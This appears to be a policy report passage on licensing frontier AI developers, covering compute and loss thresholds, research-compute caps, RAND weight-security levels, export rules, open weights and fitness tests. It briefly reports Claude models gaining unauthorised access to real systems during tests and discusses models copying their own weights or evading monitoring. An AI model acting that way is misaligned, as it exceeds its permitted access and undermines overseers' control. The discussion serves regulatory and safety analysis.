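Alder is a research laboratory funded by investors. It has trained a model with twice the threshold compute and spent three times the amount that the large tier requires, but it stays in the lowest tier because it has no revenue. If it uses the model only internally, it has not deployed it and does not even have to produce a transparency report. Its main routine duty is to report critical safety incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could still order Alder to stop using the model if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have little information for detecting that risk.

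The revenue test presumably protects companies that cannot afford an audit. A company that has spent $1 billion on development can afford one, so Congress could remove the revenue test from the large tier and still spare small companies.

Cedar meets both money tests for the top tier, but no tier applies to it because its largest model is below 10²⁶. The bill therefore has the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. If Cedar trained one model above that threshold, it would move straight to the top tier.

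The bill defines affiliates as companies that control one another, or share an owner, "through an intermediary", whereas similar laws usually say "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the bill would leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. Even a corrected definition would depend on control, so it would not include a cloud company that finances a developer without controlling it.

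The bill counts spending on security and evaluation, as well as training, as development spending, so a developer near the threshold could cross it by spending more on safety. Excluding safety spending would remove the incentive to limit it, but would encourage developers to label other work as safety. The incentive to limit safety spending affects only developers near the threshold, and a regulator may find it easier to accept that than to check which spending counts as safety.

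Officials could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. When raising them, officials would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though such advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new duties in areas such as frontier AI transparency and auditing. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in development spending over three years could then have avoided California's upper tier without entering the federal one. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill would not override stronger state laws.

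### What pretraining loss measures

A regulator could instead set a limit on how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model repeatedly guesses the next token in a passage. Its loss measures how little probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three correct tokens, its loss is about 0.77. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.15, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

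In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. The post included OpenAI's own figures, though companies usually keep such figures secret. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

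As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. A licensing authority could make reaching that milestone a condition for further training.

Loss has an advantage over training compute. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally good base model with a sixth of the operations, the compute count falls but the loss stays the same. Researchers also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so officials can use it as a warning before the later stages of training begin.

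A developer might reach a training-loss threshold with little warning. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. At the faster rate, a developer's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan's reply on behalf of Anthropic objected first that loss does not register what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives the losses of four OpenAI models alongside Anthropic's composite score for capability:

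| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on loss would have missed nearly all of the enormous improvement in models over that time.

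The second objection is that developers could raise a model's loss without making the model less capable. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Kaplan thought such changes to training would cost almost nothing. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*: a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, no matter how capable it is. This resembles sandbagging on a capability test, except that the developer does it rather than the model.

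Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks for reward, and evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train, so their next models might advance even faster once the limit was lifted.

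Ivanov tried to measure how much the first objection matters by fitting a model to 19 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks the slowdown might be smaller, because the developers in the sample were free to improve both pretraining and later training, and under a cap they would put more effort into later training.

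Regulators would also struggle to compare losses across companies. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company's software divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by characters instead of tokens fixes this. But developers also measure loss on different texts. OpenAI used a held-out sample of its own code, and oaoage reports that Anthropic's figures also come from its own code, so outsiders can compare only the trends. A regulator could keep a secret set of passages and have every developer run its model on them. Ivanov found that losses on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mix correlated strongly, which suggests that the choice of text matters less than one might expect.

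Even if training loss could be compared perfectly across models, officials would not know where to set the limit. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 can therefore be criticized as arbitrary, just as 10²⁶ FLOP can. Officials would also need a trustworthy way to tell whether a company can monitor its models well enough to be allowed past the limit.

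Kaplan recommends tracking loss alongside overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. Measuring overall capability and the ability to evade monitoring requires capability tests, and METR had trouble judging the speed-up in AI research from inside Anthropic. Loss therefore works better as an early warning than as the condition that decides a licence.

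### Limiting the compute used for research

Another way to slow the growth of capabilities is to limit the share of computing power a developer may devote to improving its models. Dean and Larsen designed their accounting scheme for this purpose. A company would log its jobs, then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 hours. It would use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and would estimate how much computing power sat idle.

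The company would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work. Larger projects would be more likely to be chosen, and an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, a company with no limit puts 66% of its compute into capabilities research. Under a slowdown, it puts 20% into research and 51% into serving customers.

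Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could achieve an error of about 6%, which would matter more for a limit on a share of compute than for one on total training compute. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports using 20% might actually be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reports. A regulator could set the limit lower to allow for this, but honest developers would then lose computing power because others might cheat.

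The harder problem is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any compute used for work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the term is hard to define precisely, but think the exact wording matters little if companies cannot use the exempt category for work that substantially improves their models.

That broad definition prevents a developer from relabelling its main research as safety, but it also restricts some real safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. If such work counts towards the 20%, the company must give up other research to do it, and may cut the safety work instead. If it does not count, the company has a reason to describe ordinary product improvements as work on reliability. Either way, somebody has to judge mixed projects, and two auditors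 could reasonably disagree. Dean and Larsen also warn that people can misclassify work without deliberately lying.

Under a limit on the share of computing power used for capabilities research, the amount can still grow. A company with computing power equal to 500,000 H100s that uses 66% for capabilities research is using the equivalent of 330,000. If it grows to 2 million and cuts the share to 20%, it uses 400,000. The limit is also much harsher for a company without customers, such as Alder, which would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out. Cedar could use the same proportion to serve its paying users. A fixed ceiling on research compute would avoid both problems, though it would need the same classification of jobs and would be open to the objection that its level is arbitrary.

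### Leaving the limit to officials

The SAFE AI Act would let the government choose the limit. Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft would let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Since nobody can yet measure that growth with one reliable number, officials might have to limit inputs instead, such as training compute or the compute used for research.

Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill would adapt as the technology changes. Flexibility makes sense because most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, developers would by then need only about a fifteenth of the compute for the same ability, so any compute limit that Congress wrote into the statute would be badly out of date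 by the time it took effect. But if the final bill does not say what evidence justifies a limit, officials could limit one developer to using 20% of its compute for research and allow a similar rival 60%, without breaking any rule.

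## Requiring security for model weights

Thresholds for compute, spending or loss mostly determine which developers need a licence. Those developers would have to protect their model weights to get and keep one.

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model, which a thief would still have to pay, at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

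Every other licence condition works through the developer, so none of them controls a stolen copy of the model. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 because users reached them over the internet and held no copies, but a stolen copy would have kept running. A thief could also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and would employ no safety staff and report no incidents.

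### RAND's five levels

After interviewing 32 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. Attackers had already used most of them against real targets. RAND sorted attackers into five grades by their resources and defined a security level for each. A system meets a level if it can probably stop attackers of that grade.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
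|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

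At level 2, a developer keeps its weights only on servers, encrypts them, logs every sensitive interaction and tracks copies across its network. Guards control entry to the data centres, and outsiders review the defences. Most of these measures are good practice for any technology company. Level 2 does not cover dishonest employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

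Level 3 assumes that the attacker may already be inside. Few people have access to the weights, and they work through software designed to make copying difficult. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team, with access to the design and code, tries to break in. The developer also needs two independent layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

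At level 4, a developer can no longer rely on software alone at critical points. It isolates the stored weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and uses confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. RAND calls for four independent layers and a security team that can find previously unknown software flaws itself.

The limit on outgoing data shows why the higher levels are burdensome. A model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If only 10 kilobytes can leave each second, a thief would need 463 days to copy it, but that limit allows only about 2,500 tokens of text per second. A busy commercial service might send its customers a million tokens a second, which requires a limit of about 4 megabytes. A thief could then copy the model in 28 hours by taking over the whole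 channel, though customers would notice that the service had stopped, or in almost four months by using 1% of it. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would cut all these times by three quarters, with some loss of quality. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

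The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND described its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A legislature that simply wrote "level 3" into a statute would be using the scale for a purpose RAND had disclaimed.

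### Which levels developers meet

Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no AI company met level 3 at the time. Keeping weights on researchers' laptops would fail even level 2, but a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort to prepare for level 5, said in the May 2025 talk *Security* that this still sometimes happened.

The same month, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger security for the weights of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic uses its own scale, but the attackers it aimed to stop were close to those in RAND's level 3. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), they included organised criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use only broad, untargeted techniques. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said its security was enough to stop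 a motivated attacker not backed by a state.

A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, judged that security at the frontier companies was broadly equivalent to RAND's level 3. It credited Anthropic with one level 4 measure, a system that blocks any program not on an approved list. But it also described a series of lapses at Anthropic that spring, including the accidental exposure of source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. None of these assessments comes from an outside audit against RAND's levels, so a licensing authority would have to commission its own audit.

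### Why level 5 cannot yet be a condition

RAND said in 2024 that no one could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. In March 2026, the task force published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Under the draft, a developer would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in "enclaves" within that network, each in a single building and running only approved code. Large amounts of data could move between enclaves only on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

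Some of the necessary equipment does not exist. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, and that chipmakers do not design their chips to resist physical attacks. New security features take years to reach a chip. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate level 5 within six months of deciding to. It is unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

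Anthropic's experience suggests that even a simpler version is hard. In May 2026, it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, but had not focused on physical security to match. It also aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of broader security improvements by July 2027. The public roadmap is redacted, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot fully check the company's progress.

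A statute that required level 5 today would in effect ban frontier models. Legislators could instead require developers to start now on the parts that take longest, such as new buildings and agreements with chipmakers, and set a later deadline for the rest.

### Auditing controls and staging attacks

RAND defines each security level by which attackers it would keep from stealing the weights. An inspector cannot observe this directly, so the regulator has to infer it by checking a list of controls, paying someone to attempt an attack, or both.

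A list of controls is the easier of the two to apply consistently. For level 3, the inspector could take a random sample of interactions with the weights and check that a second person approved each one. Two inspectors with the same logs should reach the same answer. The audit shows that the listed controls existed and worked in the sampled cases, but not that the list was sufficient, and RAND's experts disagreed about which measures mattered most.

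A developer could also pass by protecting the copies it declares and leaving another on a forgotten server. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two is feasible yet. For now, a regulator would have to deter hidden copies with penalties and protection for whistleblowers.

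An attack exercise can find weaknesses that nobody thought to list. If the hired team copies a dummy file stored alongside the weights, the defences have failed. If it does not, the defences may still be weak, just as a model that scores low on a capability test may still have the capability. If attacks of a certain kind would succeed 20% of the time, three independent exercises would all fail with probability 0.8³, or 51%. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 10%, a regulator would need 29 exercises with no successes. If each cost $1 million, the upper budget for a level 3 attacker, the total would be $29 million.

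At level 4, the budget for one realistic exercise rises to $10 million. The main obstacle, however, is that contractors may not legally intercept communications or blackmail employees, as state agencies can. Exercises can therefore give fair evidence about level 3, but only partial evidence about level 4 unless intelligence agencies take part.

Sampled audits of controls and independent testing by expert attackers give the best evidence when used together, and Anthropic's policy, as METR quotes it, already calls for both. Under a licence, the regulator should choose the attackers and set their budget, because a developer would prefer a weak team. A successful attack should normally lead to a deadline for repairs, because developers would fight to narrow every test if it led straight to the loss of the licence. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind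 them no longer hold, so moving weights to a new data centre should trigger another inspection.

The controls will usually cost more than the audit. Developers can buy much of what level 2 requires. Level 3 mainly slows and inconveniences researchers, since fewer of them can work with the weights directly. Level 4 may require a developer to change how its data centres are set up, so a licence condition requiring it is best announced well in advance.

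### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States briefly adopted a licensing system based partly on security. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. Companies that wanted to build large data centres abroad could apply for authorised status, which meant they did not need a licence for each shipment of chips.

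To qualify, an operator had to show that it met cybersecurity requirements based on FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. It also had to secure its buildings, vet its staff, limit its reliance on suppliers from countries under American arms embargoes, and report regularly on its chips. FedRAMP High is one of dozens of measures that RAND lists for level 4, so an authorised data centre could still have been far from that level.

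Operators based in the United States or 18 partner countries could get a single authorisation covering most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in those countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. American operators had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. These percentages concerned American influence over AI more than theft. The 7% limit can also be criticised as arbitrary, just as any compute threshold can.

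The rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the destination. It made an exception for trusted companies that stored the weights in partner countries under security conditions. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one. Going by Kaplan's disclosure, most of the 2026 Claude models would have fallen below the threshold. A developer that stored its weights only in the United States needed no authorisation, however poor its security.

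Making access to chips depend on security gave officials a strong sanction, because developers need chips to train frontier models, whereas they can dispute a fine for years. Belfield had similarly argued in 2024 that governments could deny large concentrations of advanced chips to companies that refused oversight.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, so nobody found out how well this worked. The Commerce Department went back to negotiating large exports one at a time. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that the announcement did not specify. The Diffusion Rule was complicated,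 but an operator could read it and work out what it had to do, whereas another company that wanted the same treatment as G42 had no published standard to meet.

### Security in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union took a more flexible approach. Its *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI commits developers of models with systemic risk to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" throughout a model's life. The Code is voluntary. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, developers can show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2026.

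Each signatory defines its own security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers not backed by a state, which sets a minimum near RAND's level 3. The signatory must also consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. An appendix lists measures such as encrypting weights, keeping a register of every device that holds them, screening staff and commissioning independent security reviews. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

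This flexibility helps developers with unusual systems and should keep the list from becoming outdated as quickly as a statute would. It also leaves more to officials' judgment. They might disagree, for example, about whether constant monitoring of staff can substitute for strict limits on access. The Diffusion Rule instead required operators to meet a named standard. California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer than either approach. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own practices for securing unreleased weights but sets no minimum.

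### Whether every frontier model needs the same protection

Some advocates of licensing would require strong security regardless of what a model can do. It is clear without a capability test that theft removes the developer's control. Developers also have less reason to prevent theft than the public would like, because they lose only their own investment and don't bear the harm a thief might do to others with the model. The link to harm is easier to defend for security than for most licence conditions, since RAND cited real examples of nearly every type of attack it listed.

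But how much security to require depends on how dangerous the weights are. It would be reckless to require only level 2 for a model that can design a pathogen, but a harmless model doesn't need level 4. Developers disagree about the right level even when they are worried about the same ability. METR reports that Google DeepMind recommended only level 2 for a model that gives significant help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic required protection close to level 3 for a similar ability.

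One reply is to set a minimum security level for every model above a size threshold and raise it only when there is evidence of danger. RAND suggested that developers could secure potentially risky but unassessed models by default. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Opus 4, which the company protected because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons capabilities. Level 3 is a sensible minimum because the frontier companies are reportedly near it and it covers threats from insiders.

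A regulator could also base the level on what the weights are worth to a thief. If a model cost $1 billion to train, a state could rationally spend $10 million to steal it, whether or not the model can help build weapons. The developer's financial accounts alone would then justify level 4. This approach predicts who will attack but not how much harm a successful theft would do, and it would give too little protection to a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Moving from level 3 to level 4 on safety grounds still requires someone to judge what the model can do.

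### Harm without theft

Attackers do not always need the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw in 2026 to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks they could access Mythos Preview, which was running without the filters that block help with biological weapons, though nobody took the weights. Ordinary customers can also cause harm, and Anthropic (2026) described cases of people misusing its publicly available models between December 2025 and August 2026.

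Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reviews three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet, though their weights stayed where they should have been. Weight security would help more if a model tried to copy its own weights elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues consider that a form of insider threat, and expect defences against states to provide much of the protection.

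Thieves can also steal the knowledge used to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation can convey some valuable methods. The thief would still have to pay for training, but better methods make training cheaper. A rule that covers only weights could therefore push a well-funded rival towards recruiting researchers instead.

These cases show that a license needs other conditions alongside weight security. Weight security remains just as necessary, because filters and customer checks work only while the developer controls the model.

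### The conflict with open weights

Open-weight developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so a security condition with no exceptions would ban open release of any model that needs a licence.

Open-weight developers argue that such a ban would do more harm than good. Outside researchers can examine a downloaded model in ways that companies rarely allow through their own services. Businesses can run it without sending private data to anyone, and nobody can cut them off, as happened to Anthropic's customers that June. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a 2024 open letter that hostile states could probably steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mostly deprive small companies and universities. A US Commerce Department agency concluded the same year that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks.

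Zuckerberg's argument is weaker than it looks. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas publication also gives the model to criminals and terrorists who could never have stolen it. And if researchers discover a year after publication that a model can help people make a weapon, its developer cannot withdraw the copies. The case for openness is strongest for models that add little to what people can already download, and a regulator has to compare models to know which those are.

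The EU Code makes that comparison. Its security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download, and it ends when the developer publishes the model's weights. The exemption for weaker models requires only a ranking of two models, and test scores can support a ranking better than a pass mark. But a model may be weaker overall and still better at chemistry, so the comparison should cover each dangerous ability separately. A single incautious release anywhere in the world can also end the duty to protect every weaker model.

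Ending the security duty when weights are published leaves another gap, because a developer could break its commitment by letting a spy copy the weights but not by giving them to everybody. The Code's other commitments on risk still apply to the decision to publish. A licence would also need to treat security and publication separately, requiring the developer to protect the weights until release and to get permission before publishing them. Officials could refuse permission if tests had found a dangerous ability. If tests had found none, officials would have to decide whether that result was reassuring enough to allow an irreversible step.

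## Judging a developer's fitness and track record

When tests cannot settle whether a model is safe to release, officials may still know something useful about its developer. If a developer lied to officials about its last model, they have reason to doubt what it says about the next one. Financial and nuclear regulators have long judged applicants' fitness, meaning their competence, honesty and resources, and people have contested some of those judgements at length.

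### Britain's "fit and proper" test

A financial firm in Britain needs permission to trade, and its most senior managers need individual approval. *Schedule 6 Threshold Conditions* (2015), part of the law on financial services, requires a firm to be "a fit and proper person". Officials consider the firm's connections, the complexity of its business, and whether it has obeyed the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms behave. For firms that only it supervises, the FCA also considers whether the managers have adequate skills and act with integrity.

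For individuals, the FCA's *Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (2026) gives most weight to honesty, competence and financial soundness. It lists 13 matters that bear on honesty, including criminal convictions, dismissals, licences that another regulator revoked, and whether the person has been candid with regulators. Competence depends on training, experience and having enough time to do the job. Unpaid court debts and bankruptcies count against a person's financial soundness, but having little money does not.

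Nothing on the list leads automatically to rejection. Officials weigh how serious and relevant a matter is, how long ago it happened and whether the person has reformed. Some items, such as having been interviewed during an investigation, prove little by themselves. The FCA also says a definitive list would be impossible, so an applicant cannot be sure what else officials will consider.

The best-known recent dispute was about candour. In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about its chief executive Jes Staley's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Staley approved a letter saying the two were not close, but he had described Epstein in emails as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends (FCA, *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban*, 2025). The FCA banned him from senior roles in finance, and he challenged the decision. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld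 the ban and set his fine at about £1.1 million (FCA final notice, 2025).

The FCA could compare the letter with Staley's emails. It did not have to show that he was a bad banker or that any customer had lost money. An AI regulator could likewise compare a developer's filings with its internal records, without measuring what any model can do.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya highlighted the judge's odd remark that Staley had faced a "difficult dilemma". Staley could tell Barclays the truth and endanger his career, or risk misleading the FCA. An AI executive who learns of an embarrassing failure will face a similar choice, so hiding a failure has to carry a worse penalty than the failure itself.

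Even experienced judges can disagree about fitness. In 2021 the FCA sought to ban Markos Markou, who ran a mortgage broker, and fine him £25,000. A tribunal told the FCA to reconsider the ban and impose no fine. The Court of Appeal then decided that the ban was right and set the fine at £10,000.

### Character in nuclear licensing

The US Atomic Energy Act also lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ask about a licence applicant's character, along with its technical and financial qualifications (govinfo, *License applications*). The commission's rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, require it to find an applicant "technically and financially qualified" before it permits a reactor to operate. Electric utilities are exempt from the financial part. In *Management and Technical Support Organization*, the commission tells reviewers to examine the applicant's corporate management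 and major contractors.

The Act does not define character, so when a citizens' group opposed a licence for the South Texas Project, the commission's judges had to work out what the term meant from earlier cases. Houston Lighting & Power had received permits in 1975 to build two reactors there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Houston Lighting & Power Company* (1985) recounts that, over about six years, inspectors carried out more than 70 inspections and investigations and issued more than 40 notices for breaking rules or voluntary commitments. A special investigation then found 22 more breaches and confirmed that quality inspectors had been harassed and intimidated. The company paid a $100,000 penalty and replaced its main contractor.

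The licensing board assessed competence and character separately. For competence, it considered the company's staffing, resources, management and organisation. For character, it examined whether the company had followed the rules, how it responded when caught breaking them, and whether it was candid. A character trait counted only if it had some connection to the safety rules. The citizens' group wanted the board to assess foresight, judgement, perception, resolve, integrity and values, but the board found these too abstract to be useful.

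The group also argued that the company's past conduct should decide the matter, whatever it had done since. The appeal judges disagreed. They reasoned that a licensing decision is a prediction, so officials must also consider efforts to put things right. They accepted that deliberate false statements might be enough on their own to justify refusal. They also said the case differed from an earlier one in which a radio station lost its licence because its reforms were mere "window dressing".

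The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Houston Lighting and Power Company* (1986) reports that the board found the company's character and competence adequate that year and authorised both licences. The threat of refusal may have helped bring about the reforms. But refusing a licence after a decade of construction would have been enormously expensive, and officials may find reforms more convincing when the alternative is to abandon two reactors. An AI regulator would face the same pressure if it examined fitness only after a developer had spent billions of dollars on a model.

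In 1980 the commission asked for an "early and separate" decision on character, and the decision took almost six years. The Staley case took about as long from the letter to the final notice. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time.

### The FDA's experiment with approving companies

Nuclear regulators inspect the reactor as well as its owner. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began testing whether assessing a company could replace much of the review of its products. The pilot, called Pre-Cert, covered software that serves as a medical device, such as an app that detects irregular heartbeats. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes the aim as approving products based on how much regulators trust the manufacturer.

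Nine organisations took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. There were only nine because an American agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions.

The FDA looked for five qualities: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. It divided the assessment into 12 elements, such as leadership, risk management, and how the company tests and maintains its software. It also collected 250 possible measurements, including complaints, defects, security problems and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and restoring the previous version).

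Officials tested whether this information could support a decision. For products they had already reviewed, they replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. For new products, they compared the ordinary review with a mock application built around the appraisal. Every product still went through the ordinary review.

The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports that short summaries of a company's appraisal raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company had passed or a full account of how it had been judged. Officials learned more from data on how a company's processes performed over time than from its written procedures. But the FDA had not set its criteria before the first appraisals, and the results were too vague to guide a regulatory decision.

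The appraisals also could not replace product reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A well-run company can still make a product that gives wrong diagnoses. The FDA was not even ready to identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal of the company would be enough.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 because it lacked the legal powers to run it. It could not require participants to provide extra information, and what they volunteered was hard to compare. It could try the approach only on new types of device, so few products qualified. Any special rules it wrote for those products would also have applied to similar ones from companies outside the pilot. The FDA still thought the idea was promising but said Congress would have to change the law.

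The FDA assumed that good processes lead to safe software, but nine volunteer companies were too few to test this, and new powers would not have supplied the missing evidence. For AI, the pilot supports using an appraisal of a company to decide how closely to examine its models, but gives little support for replacing that examination with the appraisal.

### A draft rule for AI developers

A fitness rule for AI would be easier to apply if it asked whether a developer had done specific things, rather than whether it had a good culture. Nuclear law already contains one such event. Under govinfo's *Revocation of licenses*, another section of the Atomic Energy Act, the commission may revoke a licence for "any material false statement" in the application. An AI statute could let officials refuse, suspend or revoke a licence if a developer had done any of the following:

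| Disqualifying event | Evidence | Likely evasion | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly made a false statement that could affect a licence decision | Filings, internal logs, emails | Leaving a junior employee to sign | A named executive signs every filing |
| Trained or released a model without a required licence, or defied an order to stop | Compute records, release dates | Acting through another company | Affiliates count as one developer |
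| Punished someone for reporting a breach | Personnel files, testimony | Inventing another reason | The developer must document its reason |
| Destroyed records that the licence requires | Gaps in logs, backup copies | Blaming automatic deletion | The licence sets how long to keep them |
| Missed a written deadline to correct a serious breach | A second inspection | Making a cosmetic repair | Inspectors check that the repair works |

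The look-back period could be five years. That figure is arbitrary, but a much shorter period would let a developer wait until its past misconduct no longer counted, and a longer one would punish it for the conduct of people who had left. The FCA has no fixed period and weighs the passage of time case by case, which is more flexible but less predictable. For anything the developer concealed, the period should start when officials find out.

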